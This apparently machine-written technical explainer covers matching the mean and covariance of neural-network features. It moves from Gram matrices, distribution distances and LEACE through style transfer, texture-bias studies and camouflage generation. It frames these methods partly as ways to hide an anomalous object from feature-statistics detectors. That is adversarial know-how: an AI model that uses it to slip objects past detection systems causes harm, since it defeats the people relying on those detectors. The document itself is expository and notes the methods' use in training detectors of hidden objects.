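# Matching the mean and covariance of neural-network features to make an anomaly resemble its surroundings

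## What feature moments are and what they leave out

A neural network that classifies images converts each picture, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called features, and its decision depends only on those numbers. Anomaly detection means flagging whatever differs from the data around it, such as a scratch on a metal part or a photograph of an animal that fits none of a classifier's categories. Many detectors do this with the features of an existing network. They record the average of each feature over normal data, how much each feature varies, and how the features vary together. An input far from this record gets a high anomaly score, and the detector flags it if the score is above a chosen threshold.

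Statisticians call such averages moments. The mean is a first moment, and variances and covariances are second moments. Moment matching means changing data or a network until chosen moments of two sets of features agree. Engineers often use it for harmless purposes, such as rendering a photograph in the style of a painting or making a model trained on one camera's pictures work on another's. But if an unusual object takes on the mean and covariance of its surroundings, a detector built on those statistics may fail to flag it. The object keeps its shape, so a system that recognises shapes can still find it. "Surroundings" here means the detector's reference set, which may be the rest of the image, the normal inputs of a class, or a whole dataset.

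### From an image to feature vectors

Most work on feature statistics uses convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one number at every position, and the grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. The next layer applies new filters to those grids, so the patch of the original image that a number depends on grows from a few neighbouring pixels near the input to a wide area deep in the network. At each layer, every position has a vector of features, one per channel. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) notes that the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a classification network common in this literature, has a 14 × 14 grid. That makes 196 positions, each with 512 features.

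Write xᵢₖ for channel i at position k, and let n be the number of positions. The basic statistics are then:

- mean of channel i: mᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ xᵢₖ
- variance of channel i: vᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ (xᵢₖ − mᵢ)²
- covariance of channels i and j: Cᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (xᵢₖ − mᵢ)(xⱼₖ − mⱼ)
- Gram matrix entry for channels i and j: Gᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ

The variance is the covariance of a channel with itself, and its square root is the standard deviation. Moments that subtract the mean first, as the covariance does, are central moments; those that do not, as in the Gram matrix, are raw moments. (Many papers leave out the factor 1/n in the Gram matrix, which changes nothing of substance when the two images have the same number of positions.)

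For 512 channels there are 512 means and 131,328 distinct variances and covariances. Higher-order statistics average products of three or more features. Third order alone would add about 22.5 million distinct averages, which is a good practical reason to stop at second order.

### Why the Gram matrix mixes mean and variance

Multiplying out the definition of covariance gives

Gᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ + mᵢmⱼ

so each entry of the Gram matrix adds a covariance to a product of means, and nobody can recover the two parts from the sum. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, give a small example with one channel. Let the channel equal 1/√2, about 0.707, at every position. Its mean is 0.707, its standard deviation is 0, and its Gram entry is 1/2. Now let the channel equal 0 at half the positions and 1 at the other half.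 The mean is 1/2, the standard deviation is 1/2, and the Gram entry is again 1/2. As images, one would be a flat grey and the other half black, half white.

With a single channel, the Gram entry depends only on the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation, so different combinations of the two can give the same entry. The algebra is messier with many correlated channels, so Risser and colleagues solved the problem numerically. They drew random means and covariances for up to 64 channels, and each time they found a linear rescaling and shift of the features that changed the variances to chosen values but kept the Gram matrix. Because of this ambiguity, brightness and contrast can drift across the picture when a program synthesises a texture by matching Gram matrices.

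Reversing the sign of every feature also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, as *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) observes, because the matrix is built from products of two features and the two sign changes cancel. The same reversal does change the sign of the mean.

### Whose average it is

The formulas above average over positions, but the index k can run over any collection of feature vectors. Three such collections appear in the literature.

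Style transfer, in which a program gives one picture the texture and colour of another, usually computes moments across positions within one image. Li and colleagues treat each of the 196 vectors in VGG-19's last grid as a separate sample, whereas in domain adaptation, the practice of fitting a model to a new data source, each whole image counts as one sample. Spatial moments discard location, since shuffling the vectors in the grid leaves moments of every order unchanged. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) describes the feature map as an unordered set of vectors. Each vector still carries some information about arrangement, because a deep feature depends on how a patch of the image fits together.

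The mean and covariance can also be computed over all the inputs in a class. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) do this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, using pixels rather than hidden features. They unroll each image into one long vector, which has 3,072 entries for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and compute the mean and covariance over all images of, say, the class "truck". This covariance records how pixels vary together from truck to truck, so location matters, unlike in the spatial version. It is also hard to estimate. Belrose and colleagues had only one to three times as many images as dimensions, so they had to correct the raw estimate.

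Finally, one can average over a whole dataset or over a batch, the group of inputs that a network processes together. This mixes classes, so the covariance includes differences between class means as well as variation within each class.

The mixing follows a simple rule that applies equally to an object in a scene. Suppose an object fills a share p of the positions, with mean m_A and covariance C_A, and the background fills the rest, with m_B and C_B. The covariance of the whole image is

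C = p C_A + (1 − p) C_B + p(1 − p)(m_A − m_B)(m_A − m_B)ᵀ

where the last term is a table of products of the mean differences. An object with a different mean raises the variance of the whole image along the direction of the difference. If the object's mean and covariance equal those of the background, the last term vanishes and C is simply C_B, with or without the object.

A region of an image has a feature vector at each of its many positions, so it has a covariance of its own. An input judged as a whole supplies only one vector, so an adversary has no covariance to match. A detector of such inputs stores the mean and covariance of thousands of normal vectors and measures how far the new vector lies from them, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in units of normal spread. To hide the input, the adversary only needs the input's vector to score low, and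 a great many vectors do, including the stored mean.

Checking inputs one at a time and comparing sets can each miss anomalies that the other catches. A thousand inputs whose features all equal the stored mean would pass individually, but a comparison of sets would detect them because their covariance is zero. Conversely, a set can match the reference mean and covariance and still contain a few members far outside the normal range, provided the remaining members compensate. Even without such compensation, a comparison of sets can miss a single anomaly. Adding one vector x to n normal ones with mean m moves the mean by (x − m)/(n + 1), which is very little when n is large.

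### Three distances between feature distributions

Matching moments, or checking whether they match, requires a measure of how far apart two sets of features are. Three measures come up repeatedly, and they depend on different moments.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns every feature vector into a list of derived quantities, averages that list over each set, and takes the distance between the two averages. The choice of derived quantities enters through a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product of the two lists directly. With the quadratic kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)², the derived quantities are the products of all pairs of features. Their averages are the entries of the Gram matrix, so

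MMD² = Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − G′ᵢⱼ)²

for two sets with Gram matrices G and G′. Li and colleagues proved this identity to explain why matching Gram matrices transfers artistic style: the procedure brings two feature distributions closer together. How much closer is another matter. This MMD depends on raw second moments only, and it inherits the confusion of mean with variance. Kalischek and colleagues put the objection in general terms: under the quadratic kernel different distributions can share the same average, so an MMD of zero does not make the distributions equal. A small change to the kernel cures part of this. Expanding (x·y + c)² with a positive constant c produces an extra term 2c(x·y), which brings in the means, and once the means agree, equal raw second moments imply equal covariances.

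The Fréchet distance between Gaussians replaces each set by the Gaussian, or normal, distribution that has the same mean and covariance. It then measures how much movement would turn one Gaussian into the other, in average squared distance. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, its square is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(√C₁ · C₂ · √C₁))

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and √ is the matrix square root. For one feature this reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², with s for the standard deviation. The formula depends on the mean and the covariance, kept apart, and on nothing else. It is the basis of the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for generated images. For features that are not Gaussian the formula still gives a lower bound on the true cost of moving one distribution onto the other, a result that Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing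 Simple Features*, rely on. A low bound is compatible with a high true cost, so a value of zero certifies equal means and covariances and no more.

Central moment discrepancy (CMD) carries on past second order. It is a weighted sum

a₁‖m − m′‖ + a₂‖c₂ − c₂′‖ + … + a_K‖c_K − c_K′‖

in which c₂ lists the central moments of order two, c₃ those of order three, and so on up to a chosen order K. For features confined to a bounded range, a discrepancy of zero at every order implies that the distributions are identical. Kalischek and colleagues tried it on two differently shaped distributions of a single feature, with 10,000 samples of each. Methods based on the mean and variance could not align the two, while CMD aligned them well with five moments.

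To limit computation, the practical version drops all products of different features and keeps only the powers of each feature separately. It captures more detail about each feature, through its mean, variance, skewness and so on, but includes no covariances or any other information about how features vary together.

### Three features with the same mean and covariance

Two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ in important ways, as a small example shows. Suppose features a and b are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A third feature, c, can come from one of two sources. The independent source sets c to +1 or −1 by another fair coin toss, while the product source sets c = ab.

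Under both sources, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and the covariance of a and b is 0 by construction. Under the product source, c = ab, so the covariance of a and c is the average of a²b. Because a² is always 1, this equals the average of b, which is 0. The covariance of b and c is 0 for the same reason. The two covariance matrices are therefore identical. But the average of abc is 0 under the independent source and 1 under the product source, where abc = a²b² = 1 every time.

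The two sources are easy to tell apart using all three features together. The independent source produces all eight combinations of signs, while the product source produces only four. The three features multiply to −1 in half the draws from the independent source and never in draws from the product source. The independent source has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going ten draws without a product of −1. Yet in both sources each feature looks like a fair coin, and each pair looks like two independent fair coins.

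*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same construction to study privacy, with bits and exclusive-or in place of signs and products. The released feature (c in the notation here) is independent of a private attribute (a), but anyone who also knows one further fact (b) can work out the attribute exactly.

Applying the three distances to this pair and to three simpler pairs shows where each one fails. The MMD and Fréchet values are squared distances, and the CMD column uses the practical version.

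| Pair of distributions | MMD, quadratic kernel | Fréchet distance | CMD, single features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.707; half 0 and half 1 | 0 | 0.29 | above 0 |
| Two ±1 features, independent; the same two features, always equal | 2 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Gaussian; Laplace with the same mean of zero and the same variance | 0 | 0 | above 0, given fourth moments |
| Independent source; product source | 0 | 0 | 0 |

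The full CMD, with products of different features, would separate the two sources at third order.

### What equal moments guarantee

Two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance are identical. Belrose and colleagues use the related fact that, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least further structure.

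Kalischek and colleagues consider it very unlikely that real features are Gaussian. In many layers they cannot be, because a standard step in these networks sets every negative value to zero, and a Gaussian always has some probability below zero. Their counterexample is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A Gaussian with variance 2 and a Laplace distribution with scale 1 can have the same mean and have the same variance. However, a detector that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would flag about 0.3% of draws from the Gaussian and about 1.4% from the Laplace distribution. So even a detector that stores only a mean and a variance can respond to higher moments through its threshold.

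For classification there is a cleaner result. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider affine predictors, which output a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. They prove that if every class has the same mean feature vector, no affine predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex when the penalty for an average prediction is never more than the average of the penalties. The proof takes two steps:

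- Replace all predictions for one class by their average. By convexity the expected loss cannot go up.
- Because the predictor is affine, its average over a class is its value at the class mean. The class means are equal, so every class now gets the same prediction, which is a constant guess.

Conversely, if no affine predictor can beat the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, then the class means are equal. Each condition is equivalent to every feature having zero covariance with the class label.

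The paper's method, also called LEACE, does this while altering the features as little as possible. It was tested on the features that BERT, a language model, computes from short biographies, where it removed the difference in means between men and women. Logistic regression, a standard affine classifier, could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%, so most of the other information was still there.

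The guarantee covers only average convex loss, so it doesn't apply to an anomaly detector that raises an alarm above a threshold. Suppose one feature is always 0 for normal inputs, while for anomalies it is −1 three quarters of the time and +3 otherwise. Both means are 0. The rule "flag anything below −0.5" is affine apart from its threshold, catches three quarters of the anomalies and never flags a normal input. Affine predictors trained on a convex loss cannot use this difference to lower their average loss, because the rare anomalies at +3 would cancel any gain from the common ones at −1. He and colleagues make the same reservation about AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

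They also tested the guarantee on new data, since the class means are exactly equal only on the data used to compute the edit. Using photographs of celebrities and features from four image networks, they equalised the class means for a range of facial attributes with LEACE, then trained classifiers to recover those attributes from images outside the fitting data. Linear classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network, which is close to what the theorem guarantees. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, so most of the information was still present, but in a form that linear classifiers could no longer use or never could.

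Matching feature moments over a pooled population can leave its subgroups unmatched. He and colleagues equalised the mean features of images with and without a chest tube in 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The means were exactly equal on the features used to detect the tube. A logistic regression that was also given the patient's collapsed-lung status could still detect the tube within each diagnosis group, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. Equalising the means within each group reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483. The effects are small and come from an exploratory analysis, but some mismatch is mathematically unavoidable if the two diagnosis groups have different means. Tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung, so the pooled means can then be equal only if the tube and no-tube means differ within at least one group. A detector that keeps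 a separate mean for each class therefore poses a different problem from one that keeps a single mean for all the data.

Quirke and Belrose extend the theorem from means to higher moments. If all classes share the same raw moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant guess under a convex loss. No quadratic predictor can therefore beat a constant guess when the classes have equal means and covariances. The squared Mahalanobis distance used in detectors is a quadratic function of the features, so two such classes have the same average squared distance from any stored reference. A threshold on that distance can still flag one class more often than the other, as the Gaussian and Laplace distributions showed.

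Quirke and Belrose also tested whether networks can learn at all from such data. They edited the CIFAR-10 training images so that all ten classes had the same mean and covariance over pixels, then trained several kinds of network from scratch. Simple fully connected networks learned more slowly. Difficulty, measured as the area under the learning curve, rose from 7.14 on the unedited images to 11.41 for one of them. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional design, it fell from 5.09 to 1.67. The ConvNeXt V2 loss dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the edit, which applied a different transformation to each class. Pixel values that had filled the same box for every class now filled a differently skewed box for each, so the shape of the box revealed the class even though the means and covariances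 matched.

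## Style transfer, which gives one image the feature statistics of another

A style transfer program takes a content image and a style image, and produces a third image that shows the scene of the first in the colours and textures of the second. It does this by giving the output the feature moments of the style image. The same operation would hide an anomaly, although style transfer is not meant to evade a detector. If the content image is an object and the style image is its background, the program camouflages the object.

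### Matching Gram matrices

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used VGG-19 to measure pictures rather than to classify them. Their procedure changes the pixels of an image and never the network:

1. Run the content image through VGG-19 and store the features at every position of one deep layer.
2. Run the style image through VGG-19 and store the Gram matrices of five layers, from shallow to deep.
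3. Start with an image of random noise and compute the same quantities for it.
4. Adjust the pixels a little to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, and repeat.

The content loss adds up squared differences between features position by position, so it controls where things are. The style loss compares Gram matrices, which contain no positions. With the Gram matrix written as an average, as in the previous section, the style loss for a layer with N channels is

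E = (1/4N²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

where G belongs to the image under construction and A to the style image.

With the style loss alone, the noise turns into a scrambled version of the painting that has the right colours and local structures but no overall arrangement. With both losses, a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen takes on the brushwork of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* but keeps its layout. Gatys and colleagues note that usually no image satisfies both losses perfectly. Giving style more weight produces a closer match to the painting but leaves hardly any of the photograph. Someone hiding an object would face the same trade-off, since an object matched more closely to the background's Gram matrices tends to lose some of its shape.

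Apart from the constant 1/4N², this style loss is the maximum mean discrepancy with a quadratic kernel from the previous section. Other ways of comparing two feature distributions should therefore work too, and Li and colleagues tried several. The linear kernel x · y compares only the channel means, but they judged its results comparable to those of the Gram matrix, and it required less computation. Matching each channel's mean and standard deviation also worked. They concluded from looking at the pictures that style transfer does not need the products of different channels. The textures did differ, however. In deep layers, the linear kernel produced thick strokes and the quadratic kernel produced finer grain.

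The Gram matrix is still in use. *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026) computes it from four layers of VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of VGG-19.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

Adjusting pixels step by step is slow, and Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced it with a direct edit of the features. Their method, AdaIN for short, treats each channel separately. It subtracts the channel's mean over all positions and divides by the channel's standard deviation. It then multiplies by the standard deviation of the same channel in the style image, and adds that channel's mean:

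y = s_style · (x − m) / s + m_style

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions, and the style image has mean 10 and standard deviation 1 in that channel.

- The mean is 4, and subtracting it leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3.
- The variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Dividing by it gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.
- Multiplying by 1 and adding 10 gives 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34.

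The channel now has the required mean and standard deviation, and its highest value is still at the same position. The gaps between neighbouring values have shrunk from 2 to 0.89 but are still equal. The channel would look the same as before if drawn as a greyscale picture with its contrast stretched to fit.

AdaIN shifts and rescales each channel, which doesn't change the shape of the channel's distribution, so its skewness and the heaviness of its tails still come from the content image. Correlations between channels also stay the same. If two channels have a correlation of 0.2 in the content image and 0.9 in the style image, their correlation in AdaIN's output is 0.2. These features would pass a detector that checks each channel's mean and variance, but might not pass one that checks how channels vary together.

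Huang and Belongie trained a second network, a decoder, to turn the edited VGG-19 features back into a picture, using roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. The edited features match the style image's mean and standard deviation exactly, but a detector would compute new features from the finished picture, and those match only as well as the decoder allows.

### Whitening and colouring

Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, went a step further and matched the full covariance matrix. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who analysed the Gram matrix.) Whitening subtracts the mean and applies a linear map that gives every channel a variance of 1 and every pair of channels a covariance of 0. Colouring applies another linear map that gives the channels the covariances of the style image, and then adds the style image's mean.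 With C and C_style for the two covariance matrices,

y = √C_style · (√C)⁻¹ · (x − m) + m_style

An example with two channels at four positions shows how colouring differs from AdaIN. Channel a is −1, −1, 1, 1 and channel b is −1, 1, −1, 1. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0. If the style image has the same means and standard deviations but a correlation of 0.8, AdaIN changes nothing. Colouring turns a into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and b into −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34, which have a correlation of 0.8. The first two positions no longer share a value in channel a, because the new a is a weighted sum of a and b. With other numbers, colouring can even reverse the order of values within a channel.

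The spatial arrangement is still preserved in a weaker sense, because the same linear map applies at every position. Positions with identical feature vectors still have identical vectors afterwards, and those that differed still differ as long as the map is invertible. Li, Fang and colleagues converted whitened features back into pictures to see what remained after whitening alone. In the two examples they show, the layout is still visible, and in *The Starry Night* the brushstrokes are gone. This is fairly direct evidence that a picture's layout does not depend on the mean and covariance of its features, at least at the one layer they tried.

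They also measured the difference in covariance between the finished pictures and the style images, across five layers, for 10 content images and 40 style images. On a logarithmic scale, the difference was 7.0 for AdaIN, 6.7 for the Gram matrix method and 6.3 for whitening and colouring. So whitening and colouring still leaves a mismatch in the finished picture, even though it matches covariance exactly inside the network.

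Li, Fang and colleagues also tested histogram matching, which gives each channel the whole distribution of values it has in the style image. This matches every moment of each channel separately, but not the correlations between channels. It transferred the overall colour well but broke the patterns into pieces, which they attribute to the missing correlations.

Many maps produce the same covariance, because the whitened features can be rotated before colouring without changing it. The choice of map affects how much of the content survives. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Closed-form Solution to Universal Style Transfer*, choose the map by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the features as little as possible. Their formula also accounts for the content loss of Gatys and colleagues.

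### Moments beyond the second

Kalischek and colleagues argue that in practice all these methods match statistics only up to second order, whether they use a Gram matrix, a mean and variance, or optimal transport between Gaussians. In the one-feature test from the previous section, the starting distribution was Beta(2, 3), which has a single hump and a mean of 0.4. The target was Beta(0.5, 0.45), which has most of its mass near 0 and 1. Matching the mean and variance only shifts and stretches the starting distribution, which still leaves a single hump, so it failed where central moment discrepancy (CMD) succeeded.

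To apply CMD to pictures, they squeezed every feature into the range from 0 to 1 and matched the first five moments of each channel at five layers, again by adjusting pixels. They then ran a user study with 31 content images, 20 style images and six methods. The 56 participants looked at the six results side by side and voted for the one that best transferred the style, casting just over 2,700 votes in total.

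| Method | What it matches | How it makes the picture | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | five moments of each channel | adjusts pixels | 587 | 21.7% |
| Gram matrix | raw second moments | adjusts pixels | 533 | 19.7% |
| Optimal transport | mean and covariance | edits features | 523 | 19.3% |
| Whitening and colouring | mean and covariance | edits features | 463 | 17.1% |
| Mean and standard deviation loss | mean and variance of each channel | adjusts pixels | 443 | 16.3% |
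| AdaIN | mean and variance of each channel | edits features | 155 | 5.7% |

CMD's lead over the Gram matrix is not very convincing. If people liked the two equally and every vote were independent, a gap of 54 votes or more would appear roughly one time in ten. Each person cast about 48 votes, so the votes may not be independent, which would make such a gap more likely to arise by chance. The comparison with the mean and standard deviation loss is more informative, because both methods adjust pixels and treat each channel separately. They differ mainly in the third to fifth moments, which only CMD matches, and CMD won by 587 votes to 443. But AdaIN matches the same moments as the mean and standard deviation loss and received only 155 votes, so how a method makes its picture seems to matter at least as much as which moments it matches.

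User studies of style transfer also have conflicting results. In the study by Li, Fang and colleagues, 80 people cast 1,200 votes among five methods, and AdaIN received 24.9% of the votes to the Gram matrix's 16.4%. The researchers' own method came first in both studies.

Kalischek and colleagues switched individual moments on and off. The fifth moment still added visible stylistic details, for instance on the chin and cap of a portrait. Odd-numbered moments mainly affected brightness and contrast, and even-numbered moments mainly affected colour and fine texture, although no moment corresponded neatly to one visual attribute. In another example, the red of a parrot in the content image appeared in the results of AdaIN, the Gram matrix, and the mean and standard deviation loss. An object given the feature mean and variance of its background could therefore still show traces of its own colour.

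It remains unclear whether higher moments matter more than covariances. CMD as used here ignores covariances, and Kalischek and colleagues say they see no simple way to tell how much information is lost as a result. Histogram matching also ignores covariances, but it did worse than whitening and colouring, while CMD did better. The two results are hard to compare because histogram matching edited features and CMD adjusted pixels.

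### Whether recognisers use the same statistics

A person can still recognise a cat in a photograph restyled as a painting, but a neural network may not. If a network recognises objects mostly from pooled local features, giving an anomalous object the feature statistics of its background will hide it from that network as well as from the anomaly detector.

Early evidence suggested that networks could recognise objects without relying on their overall shape. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge reported in 2015 that a simple linear classifier could recognise objects from a network's Gram matrices almost as accurately as the network itself. Gatys and colleagues found in 2017 that networks could still classify images after texture synthesis had destroyed the overall shape. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) matched Gram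 matrices to scramble images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, but humans found the scrambled images much harder. The synthesis method does not work with the newer ResNet and DenseNet designs, so this test covers only one family of networks.

Brendel and Bethge also built BagNet, a classifier that scores each small patch of an image on its own and averages the scores, so it cannot use the patches' arrangement. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the correct category for 87.6% of ImageNet images. This shows that local features are enough to do well on this task, though other networks may use other information too. When Brendel and Bethge masked several parts of an image at once, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted in VGG-16 but interacted more in deeper networks.

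For the best-known experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images with the Gram matrix style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues. Each image had the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and 17.2% for VGG-16.

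Their training experiment used AdaIN to give every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal images but only 16.4% of the restyled ones. The same design trained on restyled images reached 79.0%. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached only 10.0% even after such training, so most of the remaining information was spread over larger areas. AdaIN hid most of the objects from an ordinary ResNet-50, but it preserved shapes that a network could be trained to use. Some of the drop to 16.4% may reflect how unfamiliar painted images are to a network trained on photographs.

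### Re-tests of texture bias since 2025

Researchers still use the cue-conflict score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, applies it to networks trained to favour shape. But several recent papers dispute what it measures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer carries over colour and some contour along with texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so cues for the texture category cover far more of the image than cues for the shape category. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the background problem by masking the texture outside the object, which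 raised the shape score of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images had.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When they asked people to name the texture, agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Networks choosing among all their categories named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

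These are good reasons to doubt that the score measures a general preference for texture. But the 4% figure still suggests that style transfer hides an object's identity from typical ImageNet networks very well, even when the networks do not mistake the object for the category that supplied the texture.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of using style transfer. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surface detail to suppress texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

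| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy when images were finely shuffled than when they were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (contours and object parts) and that better training reduces this dependence. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

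The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "texture". Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. Geirhos and colleagues use it for any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. The broader meaning is the relevant one for moment matching, because matching Gram matrices from deep layers transfers local structures as well as surface detail. A network that depends on local shape could therefore still be vulnerable. The newer results are encouraging mainly because modern networks such as CLIP come close to human performance on shuffled images, but the experiment did not test objects that had been given the moments of their background.

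Kim and colleagues built new test images that show shape and texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the shape images and texture images come from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the measured preference depends partly on the choice of categories. Because the images show the cues separately, they also don't test what a network does when the cues conflict, as they would for an object disguised as its background.

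How much a network relies on texture may also depend on what the network is for. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images and found that smoothing away texture reduced its performance most on aerial and satellite images, where many categories, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures. On medical images, removing colour often reduced performance most. A recogniser trained on aerial photographs may therefore be easier to fool with matched texture than one trained on everyday objects.

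## Camouflaged objects matched to their background

Style transfer alone makes rather poor camouflage. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Location-Free Camouflage Generation Network*, gave objects the style of a landscape using both Gram matrix matching and AdaIN. The objects took on the landscape's colours and textures, but most still stood out, because style transfer keeps almost all of an object's content and leaves an abrupt edge around it. A program that generates camouflage therefore has to control how much of the object's content it keeps, as well as which statistics it matches.

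Most researchers who build such programs want training data for networks that find hidden things, such as pests on crops or polyps in medical images. They need objects that are hard to see but still present. Real examples are scarce, and outlining one camouflaged animal by hand can take an hour.

### Repainting the object

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2020) built the first camouflage generator based on a deep network, in *Deep Camouflage Images*. As Li, Zhai and colleagues describe it, the program adjusts pixels step by step, using the style loss of Gatys and colleagues to match the object to its background. A second loss preserves the object's features wherever a saliency map, which estimates how much each part attracts attention, is high. A third pushes the features everywhere else towards those of the background.

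The reasoning comes from feature integration theory, an account of human vision. People notice single features such as colour, texture and edges quickly, but they take longer to combine features from different places into an object. Zhang and colleagues remove the features that make the object quick to spot and leave some clues for the slower process, so a viewer should miss the object at first glance and find it after a closer look.

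The method has trouble when the background contains two different things, such as a mountain and the sky, because it pools statistics over the whole region. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 on the mountain and 10 on the sky, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and each fills half the region. The pooled mean is 6 and the pooled variance is 1 + 16 = 17, for a standard deviation of about 4.1. An object with those statistics matches neither the mountain nor the sky. In Li, Zhai and colleagues' examples, the method either blends the two appearances or scatters them at random.

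The program LCG-Net matches feature statistics locally. It normalises the object's VGG-19 features as AdaIN does, then gives each position the mean and standard deviation of a 7 × 7 window of background features centred on the same position. Each part of the object therefore takes on the statistics of whatever is behind it, such as sky or rock. During training, a loss compares the mean and standard deviation of every such window in the finished picture with those in the background, at four layers.

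The size of the window limits how much of the object can remain visible. If the window covers the whole picture, the method is ordinary AdaIN. If it covers a single position, the mean is the background's feature at that position and the standard deviation is zero, so the object disappears.

LCG-Net also keeps more of the object where its structure resembles the background's, and less where the object would interrupt a background feature, such as a crack running through a rock. Another loss preserves the contrasts involving the object's most salient parts, such as the eyes and snout of a sheep.

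In a user study with 21 people, 20 pictures and six methods, participants rated LCG-Net's objects the hardest to find. They compared several versions of the same scene, so they probably knew what to look for after the first one. LCG-Net took about 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 213 seconds for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

Li, Zhai and colleagues claim that viewers who look carefully can always find the objects in their pictures, whereas those in Zhang and colleagues' pictures sometimes vanish. In *To Blend In, First Decouple*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) saw objects vanish in LCG-Net's pictures too, including a chameleon that became transparent. The anomaly detector misses a vanished object, but a recogniser cannot find it either.

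### Generating a background to suit the object

Many newer methods leave the object unchanged and generate a new background for it. LAKE-RED (2024) was an early example. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses the object's features to look up suitable background features in a codebook, a fixed list of feature vectors learned by another network. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, then generates the new background from those features.

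Yang, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm*, get by without any training on camouflage. Their program, FreeCam, combines existing networks:

1. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, names and describes the object and picks five plausible environments from a list of 100.
2. CLIP chooses whichever of the five fits the object best.
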